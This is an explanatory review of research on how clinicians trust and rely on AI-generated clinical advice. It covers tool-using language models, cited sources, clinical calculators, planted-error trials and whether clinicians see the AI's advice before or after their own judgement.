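Clinicians' trust in a tool is usually measured by asking them, but the result depends on the question. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* surveyed 56 users of software that detects fractures. Of these, 48 were satisfied with it as a decision aid, 46 preferred working with it to working without it, and 38 agreed that they trusted it to detect fractures correctly. At least eight users therefore preferred having the software but did not agree that they trusted it. Confidence also depended on the software's result, as 54 users felt more confident when it found a fracture but only 32 did when it found none.

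### Confidence, preference and intention

Suppose a reply uses the 78-year-old woman's old weight and gives her creatinine clearance as 31 mL/min, when the true figure is about 29. Researchers could ask her doctor about the reply in several ways.

| What the study measures | Question to the doctor | What could produce a favourable answer anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | How much do you trust this result? | A familiar formula, or a generally hopeful view of AI |
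| Preference | Which of these two replies is better? | The other reply is worse |
| Intention to adopt | Would you base her dose on this? | The doctor is busy and the number looks plausible |

A doctor who doesn't know that the patient has lost weight could answer all three questions favourably. To find out whether trust is deserved, a study has to include wrong answers and compare clinicians' trust in them with their trust in right ones. A display that raises trust in both equally doesn't make clinicians better at spotting mistakes.

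*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) made that comparison with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each person read 21 short invented cases, each with a recommendation from a language model, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted each recommendation, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged the three ratings, which were closely correlated.

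Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than in right ones, after adjustment for differences between participants and cases. They could therefore partly tell the two apart, but their ratings also depended on things unrelated to correctness. Trust was 0.47 points lower when a participant found the case difficult. Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement that they would like to use AI in their practice, and each extra point went with 0.39 points more trust. A two-point difference in this agreement therefore went with about as much difference in trust as whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite trusting them less.

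Preferences also partly reflect quality. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians score and rank analyses of clinical cases written by language models and other physicians. The physicians judged models with higher scores on medical benchmarks to be more capable, but the effect shrank as the scores rose. This suggests that doctors can tell a weak model from a strong one more easily than two strong ones apart.

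### One model with and without its tools

There seems to be no published study in which clinicians judged the same answer with and without a clinical calculator supporting it. The closest is *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026). It compared OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that could search the web, analyse images and run clinical calculators, with the same model with its tools switched off and with GPT-4o, an older model without step-by-step reasoning.

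The 315 cases came from medical exams, textbooks and image quizzes. Each had one correct answer and could only be solved with an image. Half required a diagnosis, and the rest required a treatment or a laboratory test. The models could give up to five answers per case.

Three US physicians from different institutions divided the cases among themselves. For each case, a physician read the reasoning of the two o3 versions, including any tool calls, and judged whether they trusted the tool-using version more. The physician then ranked all three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them.

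The physicians preferred the tool-using reasoning in 265 cases (84.1%). The share was highest for treatment questions (89.6%) and lowest for diagnoses (79.1%). The other 50 cases may include some in which a physician rejected both versions rather than preferring the one without tools. The ranking of the final answers was closer.

| Model | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
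| o3 with tools | 154 (48.9%) | 101 | 60 |
| o3 without tools | 101 (32.1%) | 117 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 60 (19.0%) | 97 | 158 |

Physicians wanted to adopt the tool-using model's answer more often when they preferred its reasoning, but not always. In 112 of the 265 cases where they preferred its reasoning, they ranked another model's answer first. In the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, they ranked its answer first only once.

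One case shows why a preference for the tool-using version is hard to interpret. A 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heartbeat that a neck massage had not stopped. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first drug. With tools, it searched for guidance on adenosine in people with asthma, found a warning that the drug can constrict their airways, and switched to verapamil, the expected answer. A physician might have preferred the second reply because it showed the search or because it recommended the better treatment.

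The tool-using version was right more often overall. Another language model checked its answers against the answer key and marked 110 (34.9%) correct. The published error rates imply about 70 for the version without tools. Some of the extra trust therefore probably came from better answers, and the study can't separate this from the effect of showing the tools.

### Wrong answers in first place

Yan and colleagues also checked how often the physicians' top-ranked answers were wrong. They define over-reliance as ranking a wrong answer first, and aversion as ranking a correct answer second or third.

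| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ranked first | 49 (23.9% of its wrong answers) | 67 (27.4%) |
| Correct answers ranked second or third | 5 (4.6% of its correct answers) | 37 (52.9%) |

They conclude that physicians' trust matched the model's accuracy better when it used tools. However, some of the mismatches came from the ranking method. One answer had to come first even if all three were wrong and the physician would have used none of them. When both versions of o3 were right, only one could come first, and the other counted as a case of aversion. The tool-using version came first in 105 of the 110 cases it got right, so many of the 37 correct answers counted as aversion may have ranked below another correct answer.

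The ranking measures preference and stated intention. Yan and colleagues call it "behavioral trust", but the physicians didn't treat a patient or revise a decision of their own. A physician who ranks an answer first might still check it before prescribing anything.

In the same counts, top-ranked answers from the tool-using version were correct 105 times out of 154 (68%), compared with only about a third of the time for the version without tools. A physician's approval was therefore a much better sign of a correct answer when the model had used tools. Even so, nearly a third of the tool-using answers that physicians most wanted to adopt were wrong, in a set of cases that the model usually got wrong.

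### How much the calculators contributed

The study is only indirect evidence about calculators, because the model also had search and image tools. Yan and colleagues used the physicians' notes and the records of tool use to identify one main reason for each of the 265 preferences. In 119 cases the main reason was that the model cited literature or guidelines, in 69 that it pointed to the relevant part of an image, and in 66 that it corrected itself. Running a clinical calculator was the main reason in only 11 cases (4.2%).

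This doesn't mean calculators impress doctors less than citations do, because the researchers selected cases that needed an image, and few of those may have called for a score. Comparing the two would require knowing how often the model ran a calculator and how physicians reacted each time. Eleven cases are too few to show that calculators build trust, and they don't show that the physicians' trust was deserved.

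Visible tool use could also put physicians off. In 21 of the 50 rejected cases, the main complaint was that the model kept searching or rechecking its reasoning without making progress, making the reasoning long and tiring to read. In another 15, the model found relevant evidence but misapplied it. Four were rejected because the model left a conflict between tools unresolved, such as a calculator indicating high risk while a guideline search favoured conservative treatment. A doctor has good reason to distrust such a reply, and might not have noticed the conflict if the tool use had been hidden.

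The result rests on the opinions of three physicians, apparently with only one judging each case, so agreement between physicians could not be measured. They were not told which model wrote which answer, but a visible search or calculation would have revealed the tool-using version. That version's advantage over the one without tools was statistically significant for treatment questions, where 52.2% of its answers ranked first, compared with 30.4% for the version without tools. The advantage was not significant for diagnoses or laboratory tests taken separately.

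Yan and colleagues used o3 because newer models hid their individual tool calls from users. If a product hides its calculator runs, clinicians can't respond to them, even if those runs make the product more accurate.

### Trust in answers with sources

Larger studies have tested displays of sources instead of calculators. In the randomised trial listed by OpenTrain, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians who judged an AI system's treatment recommendations. Some clinicians saw atomic fact-checking, which linked each claim to a guideline, and others saw more conventional explanations.

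With atomic fact-checking, the share of clinicians in the trial who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. Measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings, the effect was 0.94 for fact-checking and 0.25 to 0.50 for the conventional methods. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with fact-checking was higher than about 83% of the baseline ratings, compared with 60% to 69% for the conventional methods.

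This is a large effect in a large trial, but the abstract doesn't state whether any of the recommendations were wrong. Without that, the overall trust rate doesn't show how well clinicians told right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong. A clinician could reach the overall rate of 66.5% by trusting 80% of the right ones and 12.5% of the wrong ones, which would be fairly good judgement. A clinician could also reach it by trusting 66.5% of each, which would mean trusting about 13 wrong recommendations instead of two or three.

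Two findings give some reason to worry about the second pattern. When Vladika and colleagues tried atomic fact-checking on new questions, it missed more than half of the false statements, so a clinician could see a false claim with no warning. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that explanations can raise trust but can also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations.

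A smaller trial did measure correctness. In *Enhancing clinicians’ trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, Carl, Hetz and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot they had built. UroBot retrieves guideline text, includes references in its answers and shows a preview of each source passage. Thirty urologists assessed both chatbots on ten cases of urological cancer and said which they preferred after each case.

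| Urologists' assessment | UroBot (%) | ChatGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 73 | 50 |
| Sources properly attributed | 74 | 30 |
| Sources verifiable | 84 | 35 |

The urologists also preferred UroBot for trust. They had good reason to, since 28% of ChatGPT's citations were outdated or didn't exist, and 83% gave no specific section. UroBot's citations led to the right subsection and page of the guideline.

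UroBot had both better sources and better answers, so the trial can't show which of the two led clinicians to trust it. According to the review *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, UroBot combined GPT-4o with retrieval, and the retrieved guidelines probably improved its recommendations as well as its references. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the display by showing identical UroBot answers with and without the source previews. The trial also used only ten cases, a limitation that Carl and colleagues acknowledge.

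The urologists found UroBot's sources verifiable more often (84%) than they found its recommendations correct (73%), so some answers probably gave incorrect advice with verifiable sources. Someone who checked only that a reference existed would not have noticed the incorrect advice.

### Why clinicians accept or refuse a calculator

Clinicians had opinions about calculators before language models could run them. In *Influence of research evidence on the use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*, Ban, Perera and Williams (2023) interviewed 15 primary care clinicians in the north-western United States about the heart-risk calculators they used. In a questionnaire before the interviews, 14 of them said they considered research evidence when choosing a calculator.

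The interview responses were more mixed. Some clinicians looked up studies. One internist used to apply an older score, TIMI, to anyone with chest pain, but after reading the research began to consider whether HEART suited the patient better. Others relied on guidelines, what colleagues used, or habits from their training. A family physician said, "I assumed that somebody smarter than me already thought through this." Another used the standard US heart-risk equation despite knowing that it can be inaccurate for patients who aren't white.

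Relying on a guideline is often sensible, because few doctors have time to assess every study and the guideline's writers may have done so. But a doctor who trusts a score for this reason has not independently judged whether it suits the patient. A familiar formula can perform worse than no formula, as corrected calcium shows.

Clinicians are more doubtful of less established calculators. *Antiseizure medication withdrawal risk estimation and recommendations* asked neurologists about an online calculator that estimates the risk of stopping seizure drugs. More than half (54%) never used it. Their reasons included being unsure of its accuracy (44%), its absence from the medical record (41%), and being unsure whether it applied to a given patient (40%). A language model that reads the record and runs the calculator would solve the problem of its absence from the record, but the other two doubts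 would remain unless the reply also showed how well the calculator had performed and in which patients.

Clinicians may find a calculator credible and still not plan to use it. *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians’ decision making* reports a randomised trial with fictional patients who had had blood clots. Only 10% of clinicians questioned the credibility of the predicted risks, and 68% said the calculator had contributed to their treatment proposals, but 46% intended to use it regularly. Nearly a quarter found it hard to translate the risks into practice. A language model might help by explaining what a risk means for treatment.

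Making a calculator convenient doesn't guarantee that clinicians will use it either. *Physicians' Views on Utilization of an Electronic Health Record–Embedded Calculator* reports interviews with hospital staff about a clot-risk calculator built into the patient record. One person who rarely used it called it "very easy to use", and another complained about the growing number of prompts.

Some doctors use a score without needing it for their own judgement. FeverPAIN, a British sore-throat score, estimates how likely an infection is to be bacterial. One general practitioner interviewed for *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* used it mainly to reassure patients who weren't getting antibiotics, so how often he ran the calculator would show little about whether he trusted it over his own judgement.

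Clinicians tend to attach conditions to using advice from a language model. Participants in *Physicians' acceptance of large language model–based clinical decision support tools*, a study in gynaecological cancer care, were very willing to use one for planning treatment if a doctor made the final decision. They also wanted it to log its inputs and outputs and to state when it was uncertain. A calculator trace would provide part of that log. A German trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described using chatbots for ideas about a diagnosis: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That is a sensible policy, but both findings are stated attitudes, and people can misjudge how much advice sways them.

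### A borrowed reputation

The results of the citation trials apply only partly to calculators. A doctor can read a cited guideline passage and compare it with the advice. But a doctor who sees the name "CHA2DS2-VASc" recognises a score that guidelines recommend and colleagues use, and may feel no need to read further. Naming a well-known calculator might therefore raise trust more than a citation does, and lead to less checking. The name of an obscure calculator would probably add little trust or raise the doubts that the neurologists had.

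Doctors came to trust familiar scores when they chose the calculator and entered the values themselves, so they usually knew whether the patient had really had a stroke. In a calculator-backed answer, the language model does both, so a doctor may reasonably trust how CHA2DS2-VASc assigns points but not the values the model entered. The interviews with Ban and colleagues took place in 2020, before this problem arose. They show how much a calculator may add to doctors' trust in an answer, but not whether doctors would trust it less when a model enters the values.

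A number may also look more certain than it is. The woman's result of 31.4 mL/min seems precise to a tenth of a unit, yet using her ideal weight instead of her actual weight lowers it to 25.0. None of these studies varied how precisely a result was stated, so nobody has shown that the decimal makes doctors more confident.

The closest evidence concerns machine learning predictions. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, gave 32 physicians invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with results from a simulated clinical trial and a prediction tailored to the patient. When the two disagreed, most physicians moved towards the treatment the model favoured, often before they had looked at how it had been trained or tested. After reading about the model's quality, they considered it more reliable, although they were largely unable to describe the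 validation procedures they had just read about. Listing study details beside a calculator's result could have the same effect.

Some of the neurologists commented that a calculator's risk estimate might not influence them unless it was very close to 0% or 100%. They might therefore ignore an estimate of 40% even if it was accurate and useful.

A reply that gave the woman's clearance as a range of 25 to 31 mL/min would warn the doctor that the dose needs thought, but doctors might rate it as less trustworthy than a reply that gave only 31.4. A developer who chose whichever display doctors said they trusted more could end up removing the warning.

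## What clinicians do when the answer is right and when it is wrong

Stated trust predicts behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who felt they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. To measure reliance directly, researchers have to record a clinician's decision before and after the advice appears, and some of the advice has to be wrong.

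### Two rates

Suppose a doctor suspects that the 78-year-old woman's creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. The doctor is right because the woman has lost weight, but the chatbot uses her old weight and calculates 31. If the doctor keeps to the dose for clearance under 30, the doctor has resisted incorrect advice. With another patient, the doctor may assume healthy kidneys until a calculator correctly returns 28. If the doctor then changes the dose, the doctor has adopted correct advice.

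Schemmer and colleagues turned these behaviours into two rates in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. In words, they are:

adoption of correct advice = cases where the clinician switches to the right answer / all cases where the clinician was wrong and the advice was right

resistance to incorrect advice = cases where the clinician keeps the right answer / all cases where the clinician was right and the advice was wrong

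Researchers call the first rate "relative AI reliance" and the second "relative self-reliance". Both are close to 100% when clinicians rely on the AI appropriately. A study needs both rates because a clinician who copies every answer scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, while one who ignores every answer scores the reverse. Yan and colleagues measured over-reliance with rankings, which give neither rate because their physicians had no decision of their own to revise.

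These measures are still new, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of them, finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. The measures also exclude every case in which the clinician's initial answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, which matters for calculators.

### Skin-disease questions with cited sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates with CORA, a chatbot that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed the original choice.

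Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted incorrect advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%), so they were clearly using some judgement. Yet they would have scored higher by copying CORA every time, since it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Adopting all the correct advice and resisting all the incorrect advice would have produced 692 right answers (94.0%). In a study that reports only accuracy, a physician who copies everything would therefore look better than these physicians did, despite replacing 48 right answers with wrong ones.

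The physicians missed more right answers by ignoring CORA than by believing it. They passed up 61 of its corrections and gave up 17 right answers because of its wrong advice. They abandoned another six right answers even though CORA agreed with them, perhaps because the cited passages looked weak. Exam scoring treats all errors alike, so these totals don't show which kind would harm patients more.

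### When a citation seems to support the answer

Both rates changed sharply with the physician's opinion of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, but almost never when the citations looked unsupportive. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could have supported those wrong answers. A passage can cover the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and physicians didn't reliably notice when that fact was missing.

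Paying attention to apparent support was still reasonable. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But a cue that is usually right makes readers less careful in the few cases where it is wrong.

The study doesn't prove that the citations caused the change in behaviour, because it didn't randomise how well they appeared to support the answer. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already unsure of their own answer may have rated the passages more favourably, and those who were confident may have dismissed both the passages and the advice. Questions with a misleading passage may also have been harder. To test causation, a trial would have to attach supportive, irrelevant or no citations to the same answers at random. This study had no group that saw the answers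 alone.

The comparison of resistance rates is also based on only 48 decisions. The 95% intervals are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be much smaller than 57 points.

It is also unclear how much of the rise in accuracy was due to CORA, because no group reconsidered its answers or read the guidelines without it. The study conditions favoured checking, since the physicians had to rate every passage before continuing and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. A doctor in a busy clinic might not open the passages at all.

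### Advice with deliberate errors

Randomised trials can show what wrong advice does, because the researchers decide who receives it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the normal recommendations, while the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

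Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7), and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone. If the three flawed cases account for the whole 14-point difference, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

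Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would have this effect. The trial can't rule that out, because no group received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague, so it doesn't show that physicians are unusually gullible towards AI. But physicians were still vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of training, and a hospital that installs a chatbot needs to know this even if a bad textbook would mislead its doctors just as much.

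The 14-point difference is also hard to interpret because the comparison group received good advice. It therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A physician who ignored every flawed recommendation and diagnosed those cases alone might still have scored below the comparison group. Measuring the harm alone would require a third group with no chatbot.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows why an unaided group matters. When physicians saw a wrong suggestion from the AI, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the software ran in the background and hid its wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The difference was not statistically significant. Without the unaided group, all 29 matches would have looked like over-reliance, but the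 physicians would probably have made many of those mistakes anyway.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

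Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. This trust may have come from the opening run of only ten correct suggestions, whereas a famous calculator starts with credibility built over decades.

### Reliance in working clinics

Clinicians in these experiments knew they were being tested. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model was part of the electronic record. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and clinicians let 67 of those recommendations, more than half, into the final record. The system also removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes in 118 encounters. Clinicians didn't change their notes in 62% of encounters.

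Clinicians rejecting good advice was the larger problem in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial that randomised groups rather than individual patients. An expert panel examined 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these encounters, partly followed it in 57.3% and disregarded it in the rest. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4%.

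A clinician may have good reasons that aren't in the record, such as a drug being out of stock, so the panel may have judged some decisions too harshly. Still, clinicians can let harmful advice into the record in one setting and neglect sound advice in another, and a single figure for how often they follow AI wouldn't reveal either problem.

### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

One proposed remedy is for clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment on this. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026 under a different title.

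In the study, 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. In half of the design, physicians made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and decided again. In the other half, they saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered after it was hidden. The suggestions came in four forms, ranging from a bare prediction to an explanation written by a language model.

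Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if the AI was also right on every case that participant got right. Showing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of deferential physicians most, by 19 percentage points, when the suggestion came with a language model's explanation. But final accuracy was about the same whether physicians saw the suggestion first or later.

The study also reports that wrong suggestions barely affected physicians' accuracy. This offers limited reassurance, because the physicians had few right answers to lose. Unaided, they named the correct condition first only 11.5% of the time. If that rate also held for the cases the AI got wrong, the 153 physicians would have known the answer in about 44 of roughly 380 such cases. Only those who diagnosed alone first could have abandoned an answer they had already recorded. Low unaided accuracy also weakens the label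 "deferential", because a physician who can't recognise a condition will get it wrong whenever the AI does, even without deferring to it.

Members of the public had an easier task and started at 69.7% accuracy. With a language model's explanation, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong, larger changes than with any other display.

A second trial found some advantage in showing the AI first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw its opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it second 82%, and those using only ordinary resources 75%. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, which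 was significant. Among clinicians who saw the AI second, consulting it lowered the score for those decisions in 12 cases and raised it in 52.

The two trials are compatible. When an AI is right more often than the clinician, deferring to it raises the average score, just as copying CORA would have done. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the advice, so their trial favours whichever order leads to more copying. It can't show which order protects patients when the AI is wrong.

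They also found that clinicians influenced the model. When clinicians went first, they pasted their own answers into the chat, and the model's supposedly independent list then contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. If doctors are to write down their own estimate first, the software should keep it from the model until the model has answered.

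Committing to an answer first is awkward with a calculator because few doctors have a number in mind before they run the formula. They could still commit to a decision category, such as "probably below 30". Or the software could ask the doctor for the woman's current weight before it shows a result. That would take a few seconds and would apply the doctor's judgement to the input the model is most likely to have got wrong.

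### Evidence that helps and evidence that disarms

Designers who favour showing the evidence argue that clinicians can't catch an error without seeing what the answer is based on. The CORA results partly support this. Physicians who looked at the passages and found no support kept 23 of their 25 right answers. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources people could check reduced reliance on wrong ones. In the skin-photograph study, language-model explanations didn't make physicians more accurate than a bare prediction did, but they brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI.

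The opposing argument is that displayed evidence makes an answer look as if somebody has already checked it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to adopt correct advice when explanations included example cases than when they listed important features. Explanations with example cases also lowered resistance to incorrect advice by somewhere between 1 and 25 points compared with no explanation. This matches the pattern in the CORA study, but here it followed from a difference in what people saw rather than from how they rated it.

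The format of an explanation can matter as much as whether one is given. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* examined how often physicians reading radiology cases followed a model's wrong diagnosis. They did so 25% to 31% of the time when the model gave a plain answer and 30% of the time when it gave step-by-step reasoning. When it listed several possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. The list may have persuaded physicians that the model had already considered every other possibility, rather than prompting them to consider the alternatives themselves.

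*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that splitting a combined recommendation into its components measurably reduced the rejection of wrong advice. A calculator trace also splits an answer into components. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by only two to four points and left the rejection of wrong advice about the same, at 40.0% without them and 37.7% with them.

Showing people evidence may also lower their trust in a model without making them rely on it less. PaperTrail is an interface that divides a language model's answer into separate claims, matches each to evidence in the source papers, and marks unsupported claims and relevant points the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers used it to edit text that a model had written about scientific papers, and did a similar task with ordinary citations. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail. Martin-Boyle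 and colleagues measured reliance by counting how many characters each person had to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's text into the final version, adjusted for length. By this measure, the participants relied on the model as much as before.

They had limited time, and the extra information cluttered the screen. The task was scholarly editing, not medicine, and making few edits is a problem only if the text needed more. But the result is a reason to be cautious about judging a trace by its effect on trust. A doctor could become more suspicious of calculator-backed answers and still accept them, because finding the weight and repeating the calculation takes effort.

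Disclosures about quality have a similar limit. Most of the 32 physicians in Hussain's myeloma study were still in training, and half were internal medicine residents rather than cancer specialists. The simulated trial always favoured the same treatment. When the model predicted no survival benefit from it, 21 physicians switched to the other treatment, and when the model also predicted worse side effects, 28 did.

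In a scenario where 23 physicians had switched, they then learned that the model's training data contained no patients like the one in the scenario. Their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice. One physician counted the disclosure in the model's favour: "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it."

Following the model wasn't necessarily wrong. The patients were invented, so there was no correct treatment choice, and a prediction tailored to a high-risk patient could reasonably outweigh a trial average. The study gives neither of the two rates. It does show that a disclosure can lower confidence without changing the decision, much as PaperTrail lowered trust without changing the editing.

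Two further findings suggest that doctors judge evidence poorly once a system has labelled it. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with a language model's answers didn't correlate with the objective quality of the citations. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI had sorted patients with a fictitious disease into those highly sensitive to a treatment and those less so. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors who had watched the results judged it more effective in the "highly sensitive" group. They made the same mistake when the treatment had no effect. Calculators apply the same kind of label when they classify a patient as "low risk".

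### A correct formula with an outdated weight

The two arguments make different predictions about the woman whose outdated weight puts her at 31 mL/min instead of 29.

If seeing the evidence helps, the trace should make doctors more likely to resist a wrong answer, because the date beside the patient's weight prompts the doctor to weigh her. The flaw should be easier to spot than CORA's misleading citations because it is in one short line rather than a paragraph of guideline text.

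If supporting evidence makes doctors less likely to question an answer, the trace should have the same effect. The doctor sees a familiar formula, a quote that really is in the record and correct arithmetic. A doctor who suspected a clearance below 30 now has several apparent reasons to drop the suspicion. This case is worse than CORA's in one respect, because a physician who read CORA's passages closely enough could have found that they didn't establish the answer. Every line of the woman's trace is accurate as a record, so the doctor can't learn from reading it that she has lost weight and has to check the patient instead.

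The CORA rates give a rough idea of how many doctors a wrong answer could mislead, although they come from a different task. Suppose 100 doctors rightly suspect that she is below 30, then read that she is at 31. If 92% resist the wrong figure, eight will choose the wrong dose, and if only 34.8% resist it, about 65 will.

Most doctors, though, would probably not start with a firm suspicion. They ask for the calculation because they don't know the answer. If they assume she is above 30 and the reply agrees, both they and the advice are wrong, and neither rate includes the case. In the CORA study, none of the 44 decisions that began this way ended in the right answer. Showing the date of the weight could correct some of these decisions, because it gives the doctor their only reason to doubt the result. A study of traces that reported only the two rates would miss this benefit.

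The evidence so far fits a narrower prediction than either argument makes. The prediction is that a trace helps when it shows the flaw in a form the doctor can check against something they already know, such as the patient's appearance, but makes the doctor less wary when it doesn't show the flaw, such as when the model missed a stroke.

Researchers could test this by having each doctor name a dose band, then randomly varying whether an input is wrong and whether the trace is visible. The test would need to be larger than the CORA study. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 65% to 45%, each group would need about 93 cases in which the doctor starts out right and the calculator-backed answer is wrong, compared with 48 such cases from all of CORA's physicians. Each group would need more if the same doctors judged several cases.
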